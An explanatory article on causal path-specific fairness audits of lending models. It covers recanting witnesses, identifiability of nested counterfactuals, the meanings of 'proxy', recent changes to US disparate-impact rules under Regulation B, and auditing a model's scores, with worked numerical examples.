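# Path-specific fairness audits of deployed models: the recanting-witness problem and the use of proxy variables

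## What an audit of discriminatory pathways measures

A path-specific fairness audit examines a decision system, such as a bank's loan-approval model, and estimates how much of the difference in outcomes between two groups of people arises through causal pathways considered unfair. The method belongs to causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that studies the intermediate steps through which a cause has its effect. Computer scientists began applying it to fairness in the late 2010s because models that learn from past decisions can reproduce the discrimination in them, and because simpler comparisons between groups do not separate the sources of a disparity.

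Suppose members of one ethnic group get loans less often than others. The lender may be scoring them lower because of their ethnicity. Earlier lenders may have refused them credit, which left them with thin credit histories. They may also have less money saved. All three explanations can be true at once, and people who agree on the facts may still disagree about which part of the gap the lender should be held responsible for.

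### A lending model as a causal graph

One example is a lender that approves or refuses personal loans. The applicant's group, A, is 1 for the group whose treatment concerns the auditor and 0 for the comparison group. L is credit history, M is savings and Y is approval. X is the set of baseline characteristics that group membership does not cause, such as age.

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another. Here A has arrows to L, M and Y. Credit history and savings both affect approval. Credit history also affects savings, since people with poor histories pay more interest and have less left to save. L and M are therefore mediators, variables that lie on a causal route from A to Y. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and it makes them move together even where neither affects the other. U is an unmeasured confounder.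 It could be financial caution, since cautious people save more and may also ask for smaller loans, which lenders approve more readily.

The effects in an audit are comparisons between potential outcomes. Y(1) is the decision an applicant would get if A were 1, with credit history and savings changing accordingly, and Y(0) is the decision if A were 0. No applicant's file contains both. The *total effect* of group membership is the average difference, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E is the population average. For the *direct effect*, the auditor switches A from 0 to 1 in the decision but leaves L and M as they would have been under 0. For the *indirect effect*, the auditor keeps A at 0 in the decision but gives L and M the values they would have had under 1.

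A path-specific effect is a finer version of the same idea: the change in Y when a change in A passes along a chosen set of routes and stops on all the others. Say the auditor objects to any direct use of group membership, and to everything that passes through credit history, because past discrimination shaped those histories. The auditor accepts the route that runs from group membership to savings to approval without touching credit history. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, give a rule, which they take from the computer scientist Ilya Shpitser, for writing down the quantity this auditor needs. One starts at Y and works backward, deciding for each arrow whether it carries the change. The arrow from A to Y does, so A enters the decision as 1. The arrow from A to L does too, which gives L(1). The arrow from A to M does not, so A enters savings as 0, but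 the arrow from L to M still passes on the changed credit history. The result is a nested counterfactual:

Y(1, L(1), M(0, L(1)))

This is the decision an applicant would receive if the lender treated them as a member of group 1, their credit history were what it would have been in group 1, and their savings were what they would have been in group 0 with that same credit history. The path-specific effect is the average of this quantity minus the average of Y(0).

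No real applicant combines these values, so the auditor has to assemble the average from different people's records. For this pattern of routes Chiappa and Gillam arrive at a formula which, in the present notation, reads:

E[Y(1, L(1), M(0, L(1)))] = Σ E[Y | A=1, l, m, x] · P(m | A=0, l, x) · P(l | A=1, x) · P(x)

The sum runs over all values of x, l and m. It amounts to a simulation that draws an age from the population, a credit history from members of group 1 of that age, and savings from members of group 0 with that age and credit history, then looks up how often the lender approves members of group 1 with all of these values. Statisticians call a quantity identified when the observed data and stated assumptions determine it uniquely. Identification here requires X to contain every confounder and certain variables under A=1 to be independent of others under A=0. No experiment can check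 the second condition because nobody can be observed under both values of A.

Whether the effect can be identified also depends on which routes the auditor excuses. If the auditor had also excused the route from credit history (L) through savings to approval, while still objecting to credit history's direct influence on approval, L would have had to take both of its values at once. This conflict is called the *recanting witness*, and it can leave the effect unidentified even when the auditor has measured every variable.

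### Why a gap in approval rates is not enough

An invented example shows how much these quantities can differ. A lender approves 70% of applicants from group 0 and 53% from group 1. All relations are linear, so the effect along a path is the product of the effects along its arrows, and the total effect is the sum of the effects along all paths. Being in group 1 lowers credit history by 20 points and, separately, lowers savings by $4,000. Each credit point adds 0.3 percentage points to the chance of approval and $100 to savings. Each $1,000 of savings adds one percentage point to the chance of approval. Applicants from group 1 also happen to be younger, and the lender approves younger people less often.

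| Source of the gap | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A → Y | group membership itself | −2 |
| A → L → Y | −20 × 0.3 | −6 |
| A → M → Y | −4 × 1 | −4 |
| A → L → M → Y | −20 × 0.1 × 1 | −2 |
| Age, which A does not cause | difference in average age | −3 |

The raw gap is 17 points. The total effect of group membership, A, is 14 points, and the other 3 come from an age difference that A does not cause. The auditor wanted the path-specific effect that excludes age and the direct route from A to savings, which is 10 points. An analyst who compares applicants with the same age, credit history and savings finds a gap of 2 points, and may well report that the lender is nearly free of bias.

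That last comparison, which adjusts for every input, is probably the most common in practice, but it removes the mediated routes, including the ones at issue. The formula for the direct effect in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) shows why. It averages the gaps between applicants with identical inputs, weighted by how common those inputs are in the comparison group.

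Adjusting for savings may not even recover the direct effect. If membership of group 1 lowers savings, an applicant from that group who has the same savings as an applicant from the other group probably had something else that made up the difference, such as greater financial caution. If caution is an unmeasured variable U that also affects approval, the two applicants differ in more than group membership, and the adjusted gap may be too small or even reversed.

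The raw gap can also mislead, because effects along different routes can cancel out. A group with unusually high savings might have the same approval rate as everyone else while losing loans because its credit histories are treated unfairly. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) make the general point in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that statistical gaps alone do not separate the mechanisms behind them, however much data one has.

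A causal formula also doesn't help much if the graph is wrong. Berarducci and colleagues ran their software twice on a well-known set of US income records to measure how much more likely women were than men to have a low income. The first run treated education as the confounder and working hours as the mediator, and about 16 of the roughly 19 percentage points were a direct effect of gender. The second run treated family relationship and native country as confounders, and hours and occupation as mediators. The total effect fell to half a point, and 97% of a 17-point gap was spurious, nearly all of it due to relationship. They concluded that there was no substantial discrimination. But the relationship variable includes the categories "husband" and "wife", so it is hard to see how gender could fail to affect it. If relationship is a mediator, most of the spurious gap could instead be an effect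 of gender.

### Who sorts the routes

Data cannot show which routes are unfair. Chiappa and Gillam assume the routes have already been sorted into fair and unfair, and define *path-specific counterfactual fairness* as follows: a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person's protected attribute been different along the unfair routes only. They meant it to correct an earlier definition, counterfactual fairness, under which any effect of the attribute on the decision is objectionable. Their example is graduate admission at Berkeley in the 1970s, where women were admitted at a lower rate than men largely because they applied more often to departments with low admission rates. Chiappa and Gillam call the effect through choice of department "not unfair". Plečko and Bareinboim are more guarded. They write that using department choice "might be deemed acceptable",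 but add that society may have created the wrong incentives even if the university did not discriminate.

*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, also by Plečko and Bareinboim, gives a more systematic treatment. It uses what they call the standard fairness model, a template graph with one cluster of confounders and one cluster of mediators between the protected attribute and the outcome. The model divides the raw gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts. The auditor then decides whether each part belongs to the *business-necessity set*, the differences that the decision-maker has a legitimate reason to pass on. Plečko and Bareinboim say that societal consensus and legal requirements usually determine this set. The auditor must judge the spurious part too, so the three points due to age in the lending example are not automatically justified.

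Any part of the gap outside the set must be zero in the model's output, and any part inside it should equal the corresponding part of the gap in the real outcome, here repayment. If lower savings in group 1 raise defaults by 4 points, a model that cuts approvals by 8 points for that reason goes further than the necessity justifies. Putting nothing in the set yields *statistical parity*, where the output is independent of group membership. Putting everything in it leads to *predictive parity*, where people with the same score repay at the same rate whatever their group. A model that learns the true repayment probabilities from all the variables, including group membership, automatically satisfies predictive parity. So a lender that pursues only accuracy has in effect put every route in the set, perhaps without noticing.

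The clusters are convenient but coarse. L and M are both grouped with the mediators, so an auditor who objects to credit history but accepts savings has to separate them.

### The legal categories and the present federal position

Plečko and Bareinboim connect the sorting to two doctrines of discrimination law. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, and they match it to the direct effect. *Disparate impact* means that a practice which is neutral on its face falls more heavily on one group without adequate justification, and they match it to the indirect effects outside the business-necessity set. The match is useful but inexact, because the graph does not represent intent separately. A lender that picks postcodes in order to exclude Black applicants commits disparate treatment, even though the effect runs through a mediator in the graph.

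In the United States, the second doctrine has lost much of its federal backing for credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, had referred since 1977 to an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes the regulation, removed the test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), arguing that the statute's wording concerns discrimination itself and has no language about effects. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, the date on the amended *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*. Under the current *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, lenders still may not consider race or sex. Neutral criteria are unlawful only where they serve as proxies for protected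 characteristics "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming people on that basis.

This does not abolish the disparate-impact doctrine. The Supreme Court has accepted such claims under the employment and housing statutes, as the CFPB acknowledges, and has never ruled on the credit statute. But other federal agencies are also withdrawing from the doctrine. In January, HUD (2026) proposed deleting its disparate-impact regulations under the Fair Housing Act and leaving the matter to the courts, and in August it proposed similar cuts to its rules for recipients of federal money. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing such claims the same month, according to Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

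The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October to overturn the CFPB's rule, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers' announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). New Jersey, by contrast, has adopted its own disparate-impact rule. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reported the industry's challenge to it in September.

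For the personal lender in the example, the 2 points on the direct route are a problem under federal law if they reflect the use of group membership. On the CFPB's reading, the 8 points through credit history are a problem only if someone chose credit history for its effect on the group. In a mortgage model, the same 8 points could still support a claim under the Fair Housing Act if the lender had no adequate justification for them.

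### Whether race can vary along a single route

Some critics doubt that such an audit makes sense for race. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann has argued that social institutions make race what it is, so one cannot switch it like a surface trait while holding the rest of a person fixed. On this view, a study that sends out identical résumés under different names captures too little. Path-specific methods seem to do better because they let race affect schooling, work and income before the decision. Lily Hu grants this in Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) but still objects.

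Hu gives the example of Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school. His white counterpart could be Greg at the same school with the same 3.7, Greg with a 3.9 if one corrects for the gap between Black and white students at that school, or Greg at the mostly white school nearby with a 3.82 if one uses the national gap. These gaps are empirical facts, but they do not determine which Greg is relevant to whether an employer treated Jamal fairly. Hu adds that the labels on the pathways come from moral judgments made beforehand. People accept the labels if the audit's result agrees with those judgments and change them if it does not, so it is unclear what the causal reasoning has contributed.

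The problem of the counterpart largely carries over to lending. An auditor who computes L(0) for a member of group 1 must decide whether to compare within a neighborhood, a city or the country, and race may have shaped which neighborhood the person lives in. This problem affects an audit of averages less than a verdict on one applicant. *Interventional effects* avoid the individual counterpart altogether by replacing a person's own counterfactual savings with a random draw from a group's distribution, but the auditor must still choose which distribution to draw from. Hu seems right about where the labels come from, but the circularity is less damaging to an audit than to a theory of justice, because even when a statute or a lender's own policy has already labeled the pathways, someone still has to measure how much of the gap runs along each.

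Weinberger (2022) argues in *Path-Specific Discrimination* that direct and indirect effects each result from letting a particular change pass along some routes and not others. They are therefore not shares of a total, and a change from Black to white yields different effects than a change from white to Black. Suppose a lender refuses only people who are in group 1 and have low savings, and that everyone would have high savings in group 0 and low savings in group 1. Going from 0 to 1, the direct effect is zero because a member of group 1 with high savings still gets the loan. The indirect effect is also zero because a member of group 0 with low savings gets it too. Yet the total effect is a refusal. Going from 1 to 0, changing either group or savings alone is enough for approval.

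An audit of this lender that reported only the first direct effect would miss a rule that explicitly uses group membership. An auditor should at least state the direction of the change, and preferably compute the effect in both directions. Weinberger raises the related question of whether discrimination is a property of pathways or of the effects along them, and calls this question neglected.

### Three uses of the word "proxy"

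In discrimination law, a proxy is usually a feature used in place of race, such as a postcode that a lender uses because of who lives there. Regulation B uses the term in this sense.

Auditors also use "proxy" to mean an *estimate of missing race*. Many lenders hold no record of an applicant's race, so an auditor may guess it from surname and address to compare groups. Some commenters on the CFPB's proposal asked whether lenders may lawfully use "proxy analysis" to check their own compliance, presumably referring to this kind of estimate. The proxy here replaces missing values of A, and errors in the guess become errors in every estimated effect.

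A *confounding proxy* is a measured variable that carries information about an unmeasured confounder, U, and it need not carry any about race. If U is financial caution, one proxy might be whether someone insures their belongings. Statisticians write Z for a proxy on the side of the treatment, the cause under study, and W for one on the side of the outcome.

A single variable can play several roles. A postcode may stand in for race in a lender's model, help an auditor guess an applicant's race, and reflect unmeasured local conditions that affect both savings and approval. An auditor can't infer from its usefulness in one role that it will be useful in another.

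## When a mediator lies on both fair and unfair paths

The auditor in the lending example counted every path through credit history, L, as unfair, and the effect along those paths was identifiable. Another auditor might reasonably think that a lender may consider applicants' credit history, since it records how they have repaid, but should not penalize them again for having less savings, M, because of a poor history. This auditor counts the path A → L → M → Y as unfair and A → L → Y as fair. Unless the approval rule has a special form, the auditor cannot determine the size of the unfair effect from the lender's records or from any experiment.

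### The criterion and the kite

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, gave the exact condition for this failure. An intermediate variable is a recanting witness if the auditor counts a path from A through it to Y but does not count another path from it to Y. If the counted paths have a recanting witness, the effect is not identifiable, even with every possible experiment on the variables in the graph. If they have none, and no two variables share a hidden cause, the effect is identifiable under the usual independence assumptions.

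The smallest graph with this problem has an arrow from A to L and two routes from L to Y, one direct and one through M. Avin and colleagues call the pattern a "kite" because of its shape. L is called the recanting witness because it has to take the value it would have if the applicant belonged to group 1 on one route and group 0 on the other, like a witness who changes their story.

A mediator L is a recanting witness only when the auditor classes some paths from A through L as fair and others as unfair. A's effect on L is not enough, since A affects every mediator by definition. The same variable in the same graph can therefore be a witness in one audit and not in another.

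Avin and colleagues illustrate this with AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS. In their graph, AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and severe headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. The drug, the pneumonia and both treatments affect survival directly, but headaches affect it only through the painkillers. A researcher can therefore work out the effect of AZT with the painkiller route switched off, because this removes the whole effect that passes through headaches. The same approach fails for the antibiotic route because pneumonia also affects survival directly. The researcher would have to treat pneumonia as if the patient had taken AZT on the direct route and as if the patient had not on the antibiotic route.

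### Two populations with identical records

A simpler lender shows what is missing. Let L be 1 for a good credit history and 0 for a poor one, and let M be 1 for applicants with savings and 0 for those without. Group membership affects savings and approval only through credit history. In group 0, 40% of people have a good history, and in group 1, 60% do. Group 1 is ahead only to keep the total effect positive. Among people with a good history, 80% have savings, compared with 20% of people with a poor one. The model approves everyone who has a good history or savings.

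If everyone belonged to group 0, the model would approve 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52 of them. If everyone belonged to group 1, it would approve 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. The total effect is 0.16.

The auditor wants the effect along A → L → M → Y alone, so the nested counterfactual is Y(L(0), M(L(1))). The model receives the credit history the applicant would have had in group 0 and the savings that would have followed from the applicant's history in group 1. Anyone whose history would be good in group 0 gets the loan regardless of savings, so the change in savings can affect approval only for people whose history would be poor in group 0 and good in group 1. Their chance of having savings, and therefore of approval, rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The effect is 0.6 times their share of the population.

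No record contains that share. The table gives two populations that both fit the data.

| History in group 0 | History in group 1 | Chance of approval with L(0) and M(L(1)) | Share in first population | Share in second population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| poor | good | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| good | poor | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| poor | poor | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Average approval | | | 0.64 | 0.88 |
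| Effect, after subtracting 0.52 | | | 0.12 | 0.36 |

In the first population, nobody would have a worse history in group 1 than in group 0, so L(1) is never below L(0). In the second, nobody would have a good history in both groups. In both populations, 40% of people in group 0 and 60% in group 1 have good histories, and the savings at each level of history and the approvals are also the same. An experimenter who could assign people to groups at random would still see only one history per person, and so would get the same results in both populations. Yet the effect is three times as large in the second population.

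The missing fact is the *joint distribution* of L(0) and L(1), meaning how often each pair of histories occurs in the same person. The data give the distribution of each one separately. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, derive this for a closely related effect by writing the nested counterfactual out as a sum. For the present target, with arrows from A to M and Y allowed and baseline characteristics left out, the sum is:

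E[Y(0, L(0), M(0, L(1)))] = Σ E[Y | A=0, l, m] · P(m | A=0, l′) · P(L(0)=l, L(1)=l′)

The sum runs over m and two values of credit history, l and l′. An auditor can estimate the first two factors from the lender's records but not the third. The original auditor's formula used a single value of credit history and needed only its distribution in group 1.

The cross-world independence that supported the earlier formula implies nothing about how credit history under one value of A relates to credit history under the other, because it concerns different variables, such as savings under one value and credit history under the other. An auditor could also assume that L(0) and L(1) are independent, which would make the effect 0.216. But whatever helps a person keep a good history in one group, such as a steady temperament, would probably help in the other too. Assuming instead that nobody does worse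 in group 1 gives 0.12, and the data fit that assumption equally well.

The uncertainty also affects the excused path. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (Shpitser, 2012) defines the effect along the remaining paths as what is left of the total effect, which is 0.04 in the first population and −0.20 in the second. The direct influence of credit history on approval therefore either helps group 1 slightly or harms it substantially.

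Avin and colleagues proved their general result with a similar pair of models. In both, a hidden cause with three equally likely values determines how the witness responds to A, the later mediator copies the witness, and the outcome is 1 if the witness, the later mediator or a coin toss is 1. Every experiment gives the same results in both models, but the nested counterfactual equals 1 with probability 1 in one model and 5/6 in the other.

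They also mention that linear models are an exception, which is why the earlier linear example could give separate figures for A → L → Y and A → L → M → Y. Each point of credit history had the same effect for everyone in that example, so only the averages of L(0) and L(1) mattered. More generally, the separate distributions of L(0) and L(1) are enough for any score that simply adds a term for L to a term for M. The "history or savings" rule is different because the value of savings depends on the applicant's history.

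### Which sets of paths have an answer

The full lending graph has four paths from A to Y, so an auditor who counts at least one of them has fifteen possible selections. The effect is identifiable for the seven selections that include both A → L → Y and A → L → M → Y or neither.

| Arrows from A that carry the change | Paths counted | Nested counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| to Y | A → Y | Y(1, L(0), M(0, L(0))) |
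| to M | A → M → Y | Y(0, L(0), M(1, L(0))) |
| to M and Y | A → Y, A → M → Y | Y(1, L(0), M(1, L(0))) |
| to L | both paths through L | Y(0, L(1), M(0, L(1))) |
| to L and Y | A → Y and both paths through L | Y(1, L(1), M(0, L(1))) |
| to L and M | all except A → Y | Y(0, L(1), M(1, L(1))) |
| to L, M and Y | all | Y(1) |

The first column lists only arrows that leave A, and Avin and colleagues proved that these are enough to describe any identifiable effect. Blocking every arrow out of a variable gives the same result as blocking the arrows into it. An auditor can use this repeatedly to move each block upstream, and when there is no witness, all the blocks end up on arrows that leave A. The auditor can therefore specify an identifiable effect by choosing one value of A for each of those arrows.

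The table doesn't cover some ordinary questions, such as "How much of the gap runs through savings?" The answer includes A → M → Y and A → L → M → Y but not A → L → Y, so it includes only one of the two paths through credit history. Statisticians call this the *natural indirect effect* through M, and it is the usual target of mediation analysis.

The categories of discrimination law can also place a mediator on both fair and unfair paths. In *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016) use a small model of loan decisions in which race affects both ZIP code and income. They treat the path through ZIP code as redlining, the practice of refusing loans to certain neighborhoods, and the path through income as justified. Suppose we add an arrow from income to ZIP code, because income limits where people can afford to live. Income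 then lies on a justified path straight to the decision and an unjustified path through ZIP code, which makes it a recanting witness.

Lawyers and auditors tend to sort paths by the feature the lender uses, which is the last step before the decision. The identifiable effects, however, are defined by sorting paths by the first step after group membership. The two ways of sorting agree when the features do not influence one another, but in lending the features usually do.

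Some methods avoid the problem by assuming there is no recanting witness. *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (2020) lists this assumption among the conditions for its training method. An auditor can check this assumption, unlike cross-world independence, by looking at the graph. If the assumption fails, the method can't be used for that choice of paths.

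In their worked example, Chiappa and Gillam avoid the split on principle. They count every path through the earlier mediator as unfair, reasoning that the later links carry unfairness only because the link from A to that mediator is unfair. In lending, this means that if past discrimination damaged people's credit histories, the damage is objectionable whichever path it takes to the lending decision, so an auditor who reasons this way will never split the routes through L.

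### Whether an auditor may re-sort the paths

When a recanting witness lies on both fair and unfair paths, an auditor may be tempted to reclassify one of those paths and report the resulting effect. Zhang and colleagues' method does a version of this. When a witness makes indirect discrimination unidentifiable, the method cuts all the paths that lead from the witness through the redlining attributes and continues with the remaining paths.

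Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, call this an "ad hoc repair" and say it rests on a misunderstanding of what it means for an effect to be unidentifiable. If discrimination is a particular path-specific effect and the data do not determine that effect, nobody can remove the discrimination without further assumptions. Where the stakes are high, as in predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, they prefer "failure today and a better method tomorrow" to a faulty correction that leaves the discrimination in place.

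The numerical example supports them. The effect the auditor wanted to measure is 0.12 in one population and 0.36 in the other. Counting both paths through L gives the total effect, 0.16, and excusing both gives zero. Counting an extra path is not necessarily cautious, because it can offset the path the auditor cared about. Here, the total effect is less than half of 0.36.

Reclassifying the paths also changes the fairness standard. If the auditor treats both paths as unfair, any use of credit history counts against the lender, even though the auditor had accepted it. If the auditor treats both as fair, the audit no longer covers the complaint about savings. A lender could pass the revised audit while violating the original standard, or fail it while meeting that standard.

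An auditor can still have good reasons to re-sort the paths. Nabi and Shpitser call the choice of discriminatory paths a "domain specific issue" and give the example of a fitness test, which may be appropriate for construction work but not for accounting. Someone who learns more about the job may change their mind about whether the path through the test is fair. Similarly, an auditor might decide, after thinking about Chiappa and Gillam's argument, that the real objection was to how the credit histories came about. It is still fair to ask whether the auditor would have made the change if the original effect had been easy to estimate.

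A medical example comes close to meeting that standard. Earlier analyses had found that adequate prenatal care appears to increase the risk of preterm birth through preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Bai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Path-Specific Inference*, suggest that smoking could explain this, because good care may lead women to quit and withdrawal may temporarily worsen the preeclampsia. They exclude every path through smoking and study only the path from care to preeclampsia to birth, which is the one clinicians mainly want to know about. They also reject treating smoking and preeclampsia as a single joint mediator, since the result would mix social and biological mechanisms.

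Unlike a clinician, an auditor often can't choose a more useful question, because a statute or written policy has already set the standard. Re-sorting the paths to get an answer would also support Lily Hu's complaint about relabeled pathways. If an auditor does re-sort them, the audit should at least state the original question and report that it has no single answer.

### Hidden common causes and recanting districts

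The direct path A → Y contains no intermediate variable, so it can never have a recanting witness. Zhang and colleagues conclude that observational data are always enough to measure direct discrimination. This is true in their setting, where the graph contains every common cause, but it can fail when an unmeasured confounder, such as financial caution (U), affects both savings and approval.

Shpitser extended the criterion to cover such cases by grouping variables into *districts*. Two variables belong to the same district if they are linked by a hidden common cause or a chain of such links. A variable with no hidden common cause is a district of its own. A district is *recanting* if a counted path goes from A directly into one of its members and an excluded path goes from A directly into the same or another member. A recanting witness is the special case in which both paths go directly into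 the same variable.

Because caution is unmeasured, M and Y form a district. To measure the direct effect, the auditor sets A to 1 on the arrow into Y and to 0 on the arrow into M, which makes this a recanting district. Steen and Vansteelandt explain that the effect requires an average over caution in which one factor describes savings in group 0 and another describes approvals in group 1. If both factors referred to the same group, caution would drop out of the calculation, since that group's records show how savings and approval are related. But the factors refer to different groups, and no record shows how the savings a person would have had in group 0 relate to the decision the same person would have got in group 1.

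The consequences depend on which variables share the hidden cause. In the lending graph, if the hidden cause does not also affect A, the following choices are identifiable in addition to the total effect.

| Hidden cause shared by | Identifiable sets of paths |
|---|---|
| L and M | A → Y alone; all the others together |
| L and Y | A → M → Y alone; all the others together |
| M and Y | A → Y with A → M → Y; both paths through L |

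The original auditor counted the effect along every path except A → M → Y. That effect can still be identified when a hidden variable causes both credit history and approval, but not when one causes both savings and approval. Adding financial caution to the lending example would therefore have made the effect unidentifiable, even though the auditor never separated the paths through L.

Shpitser applies the criterion to HIV treatment over two months. The drugs' side effects make patients less likely to take their doses on schedule, and a patient's underlying health affects both the side effects and survival. Survival and the side effects in both months therefore form one district. The effect through adherence to the schedule is still identifiable because adherence lies outside that district. If the side effects and adherence in the second month also share a hidden cause, adherence joins the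 district and the effect is no longer identifiable. An audit of a lender that reviews the same customers every year could have the same problem, because the more often hidden traits influence the record, the more variables end up in one district.

Shpitser's condition requires that there be no recanting district and that the total effect be identifiable from the data. The second requirement may fail if a hidden variable affects both A and the outcome. Zhang and colleagues assume that nothing in the graph causes the protected attribute.

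An auditor can sometimes break up a district by measuring more variables. If the auditor had records of people's financial caution, and group membership did not affect caution, M and Y would no longer share a hidden cause and the direct effect would be identifiable again. Measuring more variables does not help with a single-variable witness, because the auditor has already measured L.

### Strict and loose uses of "recanting witness"

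In the original sense, a variable is a recanting witness only relative to a chosen set of paths. Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, keep to this sense and suggest an easy way to apply it, which is to write out the nested counterfactual and check whether the same variable appears in it under both values of A. In Y(0, L(1), M(0, L(0))), credit history appears as both L(1) and L(0), so it is a witness. In Y(1, L(1), M(0, L(1))), it appears only as L(1), so it is not a witness.

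Some recent statistical work uses "recanting witness" for any variable L that A affects and that affects both M and Y. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (Wu, Bai and Cui, 2026) defines the term this way, and Bai and colleagues describe smoking as a recanting witness in their study of preterm birth. Both papers estimate only the effect along A → M → Y. This effect excludes every path through L, so L is not a recanting witness for it in the strict sense, although it is one for the natural indirect effect through M, which both papers set aside as unidentifiable.

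"Intermediate confounder" is a better name for L than "recanting witness" when nobody has split its paths into fair and unfair ones. Wu and colleagues use two proxies to compensate for an unmeasured L. They do not solve the kite, though an auditor could easily expect them to from a title about mediation analysis with hidden recanting witnesses. Even if the proxies perfectly recovered the distribution of credit histories in each group, they would not show how L(0) and L(1) are related in the same person.

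## What changes when the outcome is a model's own output

An auditor with access to a lender's model can find out what it returns for any applicant, real or invented, whereas medical researchers cannot do the same for a patient's survival. The auditor's access rules out one kind of hidden confounding, but it does not help with a recanting witness unless the model has a particular form.

### Scores, decisions and results

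The outcome Y in an audit of a lending model could be any of three things. The *score* is the number the model computes, such as an estimated chance of repayment. The *decision* is whether the applicant gets the loan. The *result* is whether the borrower repays, which the score predicts. An unmeasured confounder, U, can affect each of them in a different way.

*Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) points out that the output of a black-box prediction model is often a deterministic function of its inputs. When it is, the same file always gets the same score, and financial caution can affect the score only by changing something in the file. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) separates a person's true features from the values entered into the algorithm, and treats the latter as the causes of the output. So if a credit bureau makes more mistakes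 about members of group 1, those mistakes are part of the effect of A on L.

Savings and the score therefore have no hidden common cause, so the auditor can easily compute the direct effect, which caution made unidentifiable in the previous section. The auditor runs every file from group 0 through the program twice, first with A set to 0 and then with A set to 1, and averages the differences. The average is the correct direct effect for the people in those files, however their histories and savings came about. It is zero if the program does not take A as an input.

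U can still confound the inputs with one another. Cautious people probably have both better credit histories and more savings, and if so, L and M share a hidden cause. The auditor can then separate the effect of the direct path from the combined effect of all the other paths, but can't separate those other paths from one another, so the original auditor, who excused only A → M → Y, would still have no answer.

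| Outcome audited | Can U affect it other than through recorded inputs? |
|---|---|
| Score computed from recorded inputs | No |
| Approval by a fixed cut-off on that score | No |
| Score or approval that uses an input missing from the audit data | Yes, through the missing input |
| Approval by a loan officer who sees the score and meets the applicant | Yes, through what the officer notices |
| Repayment | Yes |

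Auditors can easily overlook a model input that is missing from their data. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024, *Mind the Gap*) studied defendants in Broward County, Florida. They found a statistically detectable direct effect of race on the risk score computed by the company Northpointe, but not on whether defendants reoffended within two years. Their data included age, gender, race, past offenses and the degree of the charge. If Northpointe's program also used questionnaire answers that are missing from the data and differ by race, the estimate counts their influence as a direct effect of race.

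The score and the result can also differ because of U. Plecko and Bareinboim prove that group membership has the same direct, indirect and spurious effects on both if there is no hidden confounding and the score is the best possible prediction from all the variables. But suppose cautious people save more and repay more reliably, and the data don't record caution. A model trained on past loans will then give savings a weight that reflects both their effect on repayment and their association with caution, so the effect through savings will be larger on the score than on repayment. The business-necessity standard compares these two effects, but an auditor may know exactly how the score responds to savings and still be unable to identify how savings affect repayment.

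### Why the program does not settle the kite

In the kite example, the auditor already knew that the program approved everyone with a good history or savings, but the effect was 0.12 in one population and 0.36 in the other. With unlimited access to the program, the auditor could test combinations that no applicant has, such as a good history under one group's conditions with the savings that follow from a poor history, but could not learn from those tests how many people each combination describes.

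In *PC-Fairness*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) study a predictor by keeping the causal model of the population and replacing only the equation for Y with the program. They also observe that in a kite graph, the recanting witness is the only variable whose individual responses matter. The joint distribution of those responses, L(0) and L(1), describes people's lives before they applied, so the lender's code does not contain it.

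### Scores that add their inputs

Programs that never combine L and M are an exception. The following derivation is original, not taken from a published audit, but it is a special case of a known result in mediation analysis.

Suppose the score is g(L) + h(M), where g and h can be any functions. The auditor wants the effect along A → L → M → Y alone. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even when the two parts are related, so

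E[Y(L(0), M(L(1)))] = E[g(L(0))] + E[h(M(L(1)))]

Each term on the right uses credit history under only one value of A. Subtracting the average score in group 0 removes the first term and leaves

effect = E[h(M(L(1)))] − E[h(M(L(0)))]

The joint distribution no longer appears in the expression. If L and M have no hidden common cause, the auditor can estimate the remaining terms from the lender's records.

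Suppose the score is (L + M)/2, with the numbers from the kite example. In group 1, 60% of people have good histories, so the share with savings is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. In group 0, it is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. The difference is 0.12 and savings count for half the score, so the effect is 0.06 in both populations. The argument also works if A affects savings or the score directly, as long as the score has no term that mixes L with M.

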